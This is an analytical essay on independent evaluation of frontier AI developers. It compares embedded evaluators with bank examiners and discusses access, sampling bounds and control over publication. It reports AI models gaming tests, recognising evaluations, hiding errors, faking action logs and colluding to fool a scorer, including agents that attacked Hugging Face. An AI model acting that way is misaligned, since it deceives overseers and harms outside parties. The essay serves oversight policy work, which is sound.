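Bank examiners mostly use milder measures than closing a bank. An examiner who finds weak controls on a new lending programme may begin with an "observation", which the bank can handle in its own way. If the bank doesn't fix the problem, the examiner can turn it into a "matter requiring attention", which brings formal deadlines and follow-up. Regulators now issue fewer of these formal demands, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026). Examiners' powers depend on who is in government.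 In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, as Jon Hill (2026) reports in *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Capture at the New York Fed

Even government examiners can come to share the views of the banks they supervise, a problem known as capture. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked David Beim of Columbia University to find out why it had missed so many warning signs. In his 2009 report, Beim described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside the Fed. One told him that capture was visible within three weeks of starting the job.

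The New York Fed then hired more specialists, including Carmen Segarra, whom it placed at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to soften this finding and fired her when she refused. The Fed denied firing her for that reason, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was true. She had secretly recorded many hours of meetings. In extracts that journalists released in 2014, Fed staff discuss how to avoid antagonising the bank.

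Career moves also caused trouble at the New York Fed. In 2014 a former examiner who had just joined Goldman obtained confidential supervisory documents from a friend still working at the Fed. Goldman fired him and later paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator.

These examiners worked among a bank's staff every day, relied on those staff for explanations, and had bosses who wanted a smooth relationship with the bank. Embedded AI evaluators face the same pressures, and the company they evaluate also chooses them, whereas the banks did not choose their examiners.

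| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Can the company replace the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Yes |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, by lottery | A central fund | No |
| Resident bank examiners | A government regulator | Banks, largely through compulsory fees | No |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | Yes |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Yes |

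After the financial crisis, the Fed gave people outside each on-site team more say in judging the largest banks, partly by having them compare several banks at once. METR could similarly have colleagues who aren't embedded at Anthropic challenge the embedded team's conclusions. The current information barrier between that team and METR's other researchers protects secrets, but it also excludes some of the people best placed to notice if the team became too lenient.

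### Which remedies would help

Anthropic says that money for evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources. American accounting already works partly this way, since public companies pay a compulsory fee that supports the board overseeing their auditors. A compulsory pool would stop a developer from cutting off an evaluator's income after a bad report. In a voluntary pool, the largest contributor could threaten to leave. But pooled funding wouldn't stop developers from choosing their evaluators. METR doesn't need Anthropic's money even now, but Anthropic still decides whether to give it access.

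Random assignment would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. A lottery across the whole field would send biologists to examine training runs, so each subject would need its own list. With so few evaluators, these lists would be short, and some might have only two names. The developer would also need a right to object for stated reasons, such as an evaluator's work for a competitor, and the person running the lottery would have to be able to reject weak reasons.

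Rotation limits how long an evaluator and a company's staff have to grow comfortable with each other. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, has criticised the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which regulates banks, for not requiring the case managers on its supervision teams to rotate (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*). But Gujarat limited auditors to three years at each factory and still got false reports, because the next auditor also wanted to please the client.

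Teams can also lose knowledge when their members rotate. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that a 2011 reorganisation had left the New York Fed's team at JPMorgan Chase without much of its knowledge of the trading unit that lost more than $6 billion the following year. AI evaluators would probably do better to replace a few people at a time than to change a whole team.

Using several evaluators is the remedy developers accept most readily. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects companies like itself to work with more than one at a time. But having more evaluators doesn't by itself make them independent. Gujarat had dozens of competing audit firms, and the competition seems to have rewarded cheap, lenient ones. Extra evaluators help most when two of them examine the same question and can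 publish their disagreements, as the Forum's signatories ask. OpenAI has largely given its four assessors separate topics, so Transluce's work on reward hacking might not reveal a mistake by Apollo about scheming.

A modest version of the Gujarat system would not need a new regulator. The developer could keep its chosen evaluator, while an outside body picked a second one and paid it from a pooled fund to repeat a random sample of the first evaluator's tests. The developer would have to agree beforehand to give the second evaluator access without knowing who it would be.

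## How much access a sound conclusion needs

Even an evaluator whom the developer neither chose nor paid could miss a serious problem if the developer showed them too little. How much they need to see depends on what they want to conclude. They can show that a model is able to solve a hard chemistry problem just by watching it do so, but to show that none of a company's AI agents tried to switch off a monitor last spring, they need the company's records from that period.

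### A ladder of access

At the lowest level of access, an evaluator sends tasks to a finished model and reads its responses, which researchers call black-box testing. One clear success is enough to show that the model has an ability, but a failure doesn't show that it lacks one, because the tester may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability. When the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the larger budget.

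Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then discounted the successes the model got by exploiting flaws in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

At the next level of access, the evaluator can also work with the model's written reasoning and its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. This can show whether a model behaved well partly because it recognised a test. In the joint study of scheming, for example, researchers edited o3's reasoning. Removing passages about being in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages in the reverse experiment lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) points out that nobody can do this with black-box access.

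Activations matter because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's activations, it found signs of unwritten recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. But even an evaluator who can see both the activations and what the model writes can't tell how the model came to behave as it does.

To find out how a model came to behave as it does, evaluators need checkpoints and training data. OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol began, during training, to leave instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. With saved versions of the model and a record of its rewards, an outsider could work out when this habit began and whether training had encouraged it. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori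 di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, gives the example of a model that does well on a test of whether it resists shutdown. Only with this access can evaluators tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test. However, training records don't show what the model did once the company's staff started using it.

The highest level of access includes the company's internal logs, code and incident records. An evaluator who has them can conclude that a monitor was running on a particular project, or that engineers fixed a flaw by the date they claimed. The evaluator still can't conclude that nothing happened outside the logs, or that the next model will behave like this one.

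### Why a test of the finished model comes too late

Some problems appear only when a developer's own staff use a model before its release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to the model. An outside evaluator running similar tests just before launch would probably have missed these failures too, and staff would already have been exposed to them.

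How dangerous a model is also depends on how the company uses and monitors it. An agent that sometimes ignores instructions is a small problem if it can't reach anything important and somebody reads the alerts, but a much bigger one if it has permission to change the company's code and nobody is watching. Black-box testing can't tell these situations apart, so for its assessment in early 2026, METR asked companies how they used and monitored AI internally, and also asked for the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models.

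Another problem is that models can recognise tests. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might lead its developer to block its release or train away an ability. The model still answered the questions correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the comparison samples. OpenAI accepts that this makes the result harder to interpret.

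Apollo Research goes further and says evaluators must assume that this awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. That seems too strong for tests of ability, since a model that solves a problem has shown that it can, whether or not it noticed the test. The claim is more convincing for tests of how a model tends to behave. Apollo specialises in assessing scheming, so it would gain from deeper access, but the o3 figures support its argument.

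The finished model still needs testing, because it is the one the public will use and it may differ from every checkpoint that outsiders saw, as happened with GPT-4. AISI, the UK institute, suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life: when it beats the previous best model on general benchmarks, when the developer adds tools or makes other big changes, and when outside research makes existing models more capable. An evaluator who followed this schedule would have earlier results to compare with those from the finished model.

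### What developers worry about

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had told would-be evaluators that published findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

Model architecture, the internal design of a model, is the clearest case of information that is risky to share but that evaluators may need. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic considers it especially likely to leak. This worry is reasonable, because an evaluator who has learned a design can't unlearn it. But three former OpenAI safety researchers told the same reporters that possible new architectures could make AI systems harder to understand and control. If a model with a new design did more of its reasoning in a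 form people can't read, evaluators who rely on written reasoning would badly need to know.

Access also creates security risks, since each extra account gives attackers another way in. It costs money too, because the developer has to provide computing power and engineers have to spend time explaining training runs to evaluators instead of working on new ones.

Evaluators can reduce some of these drawbacks by working in an isolated environment and taking nothing away, or by inspecting sensitive material and reporting only their conclusion. Apollo Research also proposes a parity rule, under which outsiders should get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it. This seems like the most practical proposal because the developer has already built the tools, so it would struggle to argue that sharing them was technically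 impossible.

### The 2026 agreements compared

The agreements announced in October and November 2026 differ mainly in what the evaluator can see without asking. The table takes METR's terms at Anthropic from Reuters, and the terms at OpenAI from Mowshowitz's quotations and UA.News' reporting.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI (first assessment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about subversion | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
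| Material | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff see them | Relevant code and training data, selected models and checkpoints, records of rewards and reasoning, monitoring systems | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Only the agreed claims, models and periods | Only "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements" |
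| Grounds for withholding more | None reported beyond the excluded categories | Technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because data are unfavourable | OpenAI has not defined them publicly |

METR can look at most things at Anthropic, apart from a short list of exceptions, while Apollo can look at what it and OpenAI have agreed is relevant. The difference matters most when evaluators find something unexpected. If METR's staff came across a reference to an incident on another Anthropic project, they could probably look it up that afternoon. Apollo's staff might first have to ask OpenAI to widen the agreement.

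News reports differ on what Anthropic's exceptions mean. Reuters' fuller story says the three categories are off limits to METR. A shorter Reuters story, which CNA ran as *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, says Anthropic may remove them from METR's reports. This matters because an evaluator who had seen the architecture could take it into account even if they couldn't publish it. The stricter reading seems right for architecture, at least, since the Hindustan Times article says Anthropic excluded it from what employees should share with METR.

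OpenAI's promise not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable is useful but hard to check. A training record could be embarrassing and also contain valuable intellectual property, and Apollo would have to dispute a decision to withhold it without being able to read it.

METR has more freedom than Apollo in one respect, because it chooses what to investigate within the run it is assessing. But according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, the company acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally get about as much access to code and infrastructure as the developer's own researchers on the same subjects, including its simulation tools and the code it uses to train models.

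### Could the limits prevent a finding?

Before the December quarrel, Apollo had said that the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). The research group Nightingale agreed with Alex Meinke's complaint about the narrow scope. It wrote in a memo that Apollo had less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little to check what Apollo was supposed to assess. Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

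According to Infobae, Mark Chen replied for OpenAI that evaluators already had access to transcripts, monitors and the company's largest training run so far, as well as contact with staff.

Both could be partly right, because Apollo's four claims need different evidence. A single large training run might be enough to judge whether that run rewarded subversion, but it would be poor evidence about other models, whose training may have rewarded different things. It also could not show whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, which happens after or alongside training and is recorded elsewhere. Chen's mention of transcripts doesn't resolve this, because it isn't clear which transcripts he meant.

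So Nightingale's prediction is plausible for the claim about internal use, unless OpenAI widens the access. It is less convincing for the claim about training, where Apollo could reach a firm but narrow finding. The pilot has two stages, and the public dispute was about initial access, so the second stage may provide the missing records.

### What a clean sample can prove

Even an evaluator who has all the logs can read only some of them. If they read a random sample and find no instance of a problem, they can put an upper limit on how common it is.

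The earlier calculation for Apollo's third claim, with 3,000 clean records, works for any number *n*. If a fraction *p* of all records contain the event, the 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which *n* clean records would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 clean records, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. With 300 records it is 1%, and with 30,000 it is 0.01%. An evaluator who wants a bound ten times tighter therefore has to read ten times as many records.

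The rule fails if the company picks the records. Suppose a company has 100,000 records, and 2,000 of them (2%) contain the event, all from one project. If it hands over 3,000 records from its other projects, the evaluator finds nothing and calculates an upper bound of 0.1%, although the true rate is twenty times that. The company may have left the project out only to protect a trade secret, which OpenAI's terms with Apollo permit. Evaluators therefore need a complete index of the records and the right to draw the sample themselves. They could also compare the index with figures the company keeps for other reasons, such as its computing bills.

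The rule also assumes that readers always recognise the event. If they notice only a fraction *d* of the cases they read, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). With 3,000 clean records, the bound would be 0.2% if readers notice half the cases and 1% if they notice one in ten. If a model never writes down what it is trying to do, and its actions look innocent, *d* could be zero and the clean records would give no bound.

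Records can also be related to each other. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the bad records would have come in a group. If 3,000 records come from 30 separate exercises, and the agents in each exercise tend to behave alike, the evaluator has closer to 30 independent observations than 3,000. The bound would then be about 10%.

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, serious incidents. Anthropic found four break-ins by its models after extending its search to about 481 million transcripts. If each break-in appeared in only one transcript, an evaluator reading transcripts at random would have to read more than half of the archive for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An evaluator looking for such incidents needs permission to search the whole archive by computer, as well as to read a sample.

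### Can six people use so much access?

Suppose six evaluators each read for six hours a day and spend ten minutes on each record. Together they read 216 records a day, so 3,000 records take them about 14 working days. If they did nothing else for the four months of Apollo's pilot, they would read roughly 18,000 records and get a bound of just under 0.02%.

Evaluators use AI agents for much of the reading, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did. The investigators acknowledged in their report that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers, according to Mother Jones. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

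Under the formula, this could still be worthwhile. Agents that read a million randomly drawn records and recognise only one event in ten would give a bound of 0.003%, much tighter than six people could achieve by reading perfectly for four months. But this works only if the agents' mistakes are spread evenly across kinds of event. If they always miss the same kind, reading more records won't help, so people would still need to check a sample of the records the agents had cleared.

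Jacob Krell doubts that six people can audit a frontier lab, but he would still rather have METR's team at Anthropic than not. He told Global Security Mag that the test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. He also compared the team unfavourably with those at large banks, which have resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of experience.

A small outside team doesn't have to repeat all of the developer's work. Apollo Research accepts that developers know far more about their own training runs than outsiders could learn, but argues that outsiders can specialise in something that isn't central to building products, such as detecting scheming, and use that skill at several companies. This works only if several companies give them access.

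Team size also makes OpenAI's narrow assignments somewhat easier to defend. Apollo has six people for four claims, whereas METR has six for a whole company's risks, incidents and practices. A narrow question that a team can answer thoroughly may be more useful than broad access that it can't use. OpenAI's large say in setting the pilot's scope is a bigger problem than how narrow that scope is.

### Evaluators' own security

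An evaluator that works with several developers may hold secrets belonging to all of them. That makes it attractive to thieves, and it probably has far less to spend on security than the developers do.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which covers information only a few METR staff can see. METR mainly intends the rules to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. They also limit the damage a dishonest employee could do, because fewer people know each secret.

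The companies prefer to keep the material on their own equipment. Apollo's staff work on OpenAI's machines, and METR's team has laptops issued by Anthropic, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This is sensible, because evaluators are less likely to lose files that stay on company equipment. But a company that controls the laptop may be able to see which files an evaluator opened and what they searched for. It could learn where an investigation was heading before the evaluator was ready to discuss it.

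Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, because they need to keep some test questions hidden from developers. Questions that reach the developer may end up in the training data, and a later model could pass because it had seen the answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise treat security as a need on both sides, and examine technical safeguards for remote evaluations by outsiders.

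As a reasonable minimum, evaluators could protect a developer's material at least as well as the developer does, or leave it on the developer's premises. In return, the developer could agree not to read evaluators' notes or private tests, to log any access by its administrators, and to let the evaluators inspect that log.

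## Who controls what is published

Evaluators with all the access they want may still need the developer's agreement before they can tell anyone what they found. A developer can hold five different powers over a report:

- *Comment*: the developer reads a draft and suggests changes, which the evaluator may refuse.
- *Delay*: the developer can hold the report back for a time.
- *Redaction*: the developer can remove particular passages.
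- *Approval*: the developer can stop the whole report.
- *A ban on mentioning removals*: the evaluator can't say that the developer took anything out.

Contracts can combine these powers. Each one changes what a reader can conclude when a report doesn't mention a problem, or when no report appears.

### What silence means under each power

The right to comment on a report before publication gives a developer the least control over it. If the evaluator can refuse every suggestion and the report mentions no problems with a monitoring system, the evaluator probably found none or found only problems it considered minor. But readers can't tell how much the developer's comments softened the wording.

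When evaluators delay publishing a report, readers can't infer anything from its absence until the deadline passes. If the delay has no fixed end, they can't distinguish a late report from a suppressed one. Security researchers have long experience with fixed delays. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days before it publishes the details, or seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

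Redaction does less harm when the evaluator can describe the cuts. METR's Sato told a reader that METR's GPT-5 report left out details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions. Readers still have to trust him on that, but they have less reason to suspect that something worse was removed.

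When a developer must approve publication, a missing report is hard to interpret. In 1987 the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper versions. Her contract required the company's written consent to publish. She found that the cheaper versions worked just as well. A leading medical journal was about to print her paper in January 1995, but she withdrew it because the company objected. It appeared in April 1997. Doctors who had never heard of the study had no reason to notice that it was missing. Announcing an evaluation at the start therefore gives some protection. Apollo has said publicly that it will publish two reports on OpenAI, so people will ask questions if only one appears.

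A ban on mentioning removals does the most damage, because it also makes reports that found nothing serious less believable. Suppose evaluators write 100 reports, 20 of which contain a serious finding. The developer removes the serious finding from 10 of these and makes harmless cuts, such as customers' names, in 20 of the other 80. If nobody may mention the cuts, readers see 90 reports without a serious finding and can't tell which 10 originally had one. If evaluators mark every cut, readers know that 60 of those 90 had nothing removed, and they can concentrate on the other 30, 10 of which lost a serious finding.

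### The negotiations of October 2026

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with private talks who said that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October.

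Both companies feared leaks. One of Reuters' sources said the two sides had discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. These measures would protect secrets from disloyal staff more directly than control over reports would, since someone can pass a secret to a rival without publishing it. METR has since agreed to work at both companies, so if they adopted the ban, it can only apply to individual evaluators.

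Anthropic's position seems to have changed within days. One person told Reuters that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. On 14 October METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its three tiers the next day. The change began before Reuters published its story, so the story can't have started it, but Reuters' questions may have contributed.

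Anthropic told Reuters that it would be inaccurate to describe all of its discussions with evaluators as seeking significant control. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. With new evaluators, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

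Neither reply really contradicts Reuters' sources. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some reports, and a company can control much of a report through redactions without approving the full text. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. But Reuters' sources were anonymous, and only one described the change at Anthropic.

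### The clauses that resulted

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for requiring approval to publish in its lowest tier, because a newcomer may not know which details would help an attacker. But SecureBio, which is in that tier, has to write its review while hoping Anthropic will give it stronger publication rights afterwards.

In the two higher tiers, where Anthropic can require redactions but not veto a report, evaluators may publicly dispute a redaction if they don't reveal what it covers. Clubic reports that redactions must fall within narrow categories fixed in advance, and describes them separately from the material METR may not see. It also reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets. Evaluators may well need to discuss both, because training methods can explain why a model misbehaves.

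Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", in Apollo's words as quoted by Mowshowitz. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can also say when OpenAI has declined to give an attestation, a formal confirmation of something Apollo learned from an employee. UA.News reports that OpenAI will be able to limit the evidence Apollo publishes, although the word "request" might suggest that Apollo can refuse.

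| | Can the developer stop the report? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest tier | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | Not reported |
| Anthropic, two higher tiers | No | Material in narrow categories | That it disputes them, without revealing the content |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval of full texts | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How they affect its conclusions |
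| AI Evaluator Forum's minimum | No | Material that would harm a short list of interests, within a time limit | The terms of the evaluation and the nature of its access |

Anthropic's categories are probably easier to enforce than OpenAI's rule about reasons. An evaluator who has read a passage can say whether it contains, say, a figure for computing power, but will find it much harder to show why a company wanted it removed. OpenAI's similar promise about withholding data has the same problem. Readers mainly want to know how much of the conclusion they can still rely on, so Apollo's right to explain the effect of a cut is more useful to them than a statement that Apollo disagrees.

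Even the evaluators' own demands, set out by AI Evaluator Forum, allow companies to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety. The Forum differs from the companies mainly in asking for full editorial control for evaluators and a time limit on the redaction process.

### The Hugging Face investigation and its terms

The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face came before these agreements, and OpenAI had much wider power to redact. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. METR was not paid, but it used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models on the records.

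The agreement covered seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before. OpenAI asked for the other, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs, so a lack of criticism of the safeguards in their report isn't evidence that they were adequate. The investigators also didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

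OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Almost everything they found was non-public until they published it, so in practice OpenAI had something close to the power to approve what they published.

### What the investigators found

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent had to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some agents with impossible tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

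Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that would prove they had succeeded. But they believed the scoring program would read the record of their actions and disqualify anyone who had got the code another way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without doing anything more.

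The agents instead began a large joint effort to fool the scoring program. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scoring worked, and they recognised that this was outside their task. Some also found a way to fake entries in the record of their actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained faked commands, all of which were small tests.

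METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and about 5% to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI removed

The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty extracts in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, part of the name of the agent that assigned tasks, and some context about how the research model was trained and used. It cited intellectual property as the reason in each case.

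The thirty-extract limit probably withheld little of importance, since readers can still learn what an agent was planning from a careful paraphrase. The cut about training matters more, because readers would need to know how this model learned its behavior to judge whether other models might behave the same way. The agreed scope had already excluded the question of how it learned.

OpenAI also commented on the draft. In response, METR made corrections and changes to "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Some of these may have improved the report, but a change of emphasis can also make a serious finding less prominent, and readers can't tell from a general statement which parts changed.

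According to the "redaction summary statement" near the top of the report, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions", except where the report notes otherwise. Any of the redactions that the report does note, including the one about training, might therefore be important, though a hurried reader could take the statement to mean that OpenAI removed nothing important.

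The statement is still a clever device. The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. If they had been unable to agree on something important, the investigators would have had to change the statement, which would have warned readers even without details. Some internet companies similarly state at regular intervals that they have received no secret government orders, so that users will notice if the statement disappears. METR had used nearly the same sentence in May for its assessment of four companies. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose but, according to METR, had "no editorial control".

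### Do the conclusions stand?

The investigators say they do. But they also wrote in a footnote that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They said this affected their judgment as they drafted, edited and agreed redactions. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if nobody says so, that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

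The investigators were honest to include the footnote, and there are good reasons to believe their main findings. They described in detail how hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly joined an attack. They also listed many weaknesses in their own methods, including their reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the transcripts. Their caution more likely led them to soften the tone or omit a criticism, which outsiders can't detect without comparing the private and public reports.

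OpenAI published its own account on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside report. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI acknowledges that the outsiders' work informed its analysis. The outsiders had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm it, so their work is not an endorsement of OpenAI's version.

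One reader, commenting under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators for the terms. The reader objected to the company taking credit for an independent investigation after demanding "extremely restrictive terms", and wanted a neutral body to have the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an accident, by law if necessary. That seems a fair standard for serious incidents. In August 2026, though, accepting OpenAI's terms was probably the only way for outsiders to see the transcripts, and the public learned a great deal from them.

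### Who hears of an urgent danger first

The investigators first arrived on 29 July and published on 26 August. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted in their draft reports that this set had gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller one. If they had published in the first week of August, their evidence would have been far weaker. But if they had found an attack still under way, four weeks would have been much too long to wait.

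An embedded evaluator who finds a danger will nearly always tell the developer first, and usually should, because only the developer can switch the model off. If the developer does nothing, deciding whom to tell next is harder. AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have "prompt and unfiltered communication" with a company's board and other oversight bodies. This would help if managers were ignoring a danger that the directors would take seriously, but not much if the directors agreed with the managers.

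It is less clear whether an evaluator may warn a government or the public before a report is ready. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo concern two finished reports. Reuters' account of METR's terms at Anthropic likewise covers METR's published assessments and doesn't mention emergencies. The contracts may contain an emergency clause, and if they do, the companies could easily say so publicly. Laws on incident reporting don't resolve this if they require only the developer to report.

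Evaluators should settle who controls publication before they start, as a case from medicine shows. In 1996 Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, came to believe that a drug she was testing was losing its effect in some patients. The manufacturer, Apotex, disagreed. It ended the trials and threatened legal action if she disclosed her concerns, but she told her patients anyway. Regulators in Europe and the United States later approved the drug for some patients, so her warning didn't settle the scientific question. But her patients were taking the drug at the time and needed to know that their doctor was worried.

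Early warnings can also be wrong. Until their third visit, the Hugging Face investigators misunderstood what one of the most common names on the message board referred to, and one of their AI assistants left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. A false public alarm could damage a company and make people less likely to believe the next warning.

Evaluators could reduce this risk by warning a body that can check their claims. The US and UK institutes already test unreleased models and handle confidential material, so an agreement could let an evaluator brief one of them as soon as it believes a serious danger is continuing. The agreement could then let the evaluator publish a short notice if the developer hasn't acted within a fixed number of days. Project Zero offers a possible model for the notice. In 2025 it began a trial in which it names the company whose product has a flaw within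 about a week of reporting it, but withholds the technical details.

### What openness about limits can repair

All the clauses for experienced evaluators give them some right to say what they couldn't see, test or publish. This right stops a developer from getting credit for an examination that didn't take place. If Apollo writes that it couldn't assess how a model was used inside OpenAI, OpenAI can't easily cite Apollo's report as evidence that the model behaved well in internal use. OpenAI may also provide the records Apollo needs for that assessment to avoid such a statement.

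But readers who know that evidence is missing still can't evaluate it. For example, specialists who doubt METR's November estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research can't check the redacted reasoning for mistakes, so they have to either accept METR's word or ignore the estimate.

Evaluators can't disclose a limit they don't know about. If a developer leaves a project out of the index it gives them, they may sincerely report that they saw everything relevant. A statement about redactions also doesn't cover what evaluators left out because they wanted the developer to invite them back.

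A government institute, or another evaluator that doesn't depend on the same developer, could fix some of this by reading the private and public versions of a report and stating whether the public one gives a fair account. Nuclear regulators already have similar access to their industry's confidential reviews. The developer would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets, but only with the two reports, which are much easier to protect than the records behind them.

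## What the law requires and what governments only ask

Nearly all the terms described so far are voluntary, and a developer could offer worse ones next year. Lawmakers have started to reduce this discretion. A law can require a developer to have an outside examination, limit who may carry it out, require incident reporting, or let officials examine a model themselves. Most current measures do only one or two of these.

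| Measure | Main effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers assess their models and report incidents; the European Commission can examine models itself | Duties began in August 2025, the Commission's powers in August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Companies that sign use outside evaluators, with exceptions | In use, but signing is voluntary |
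| California SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
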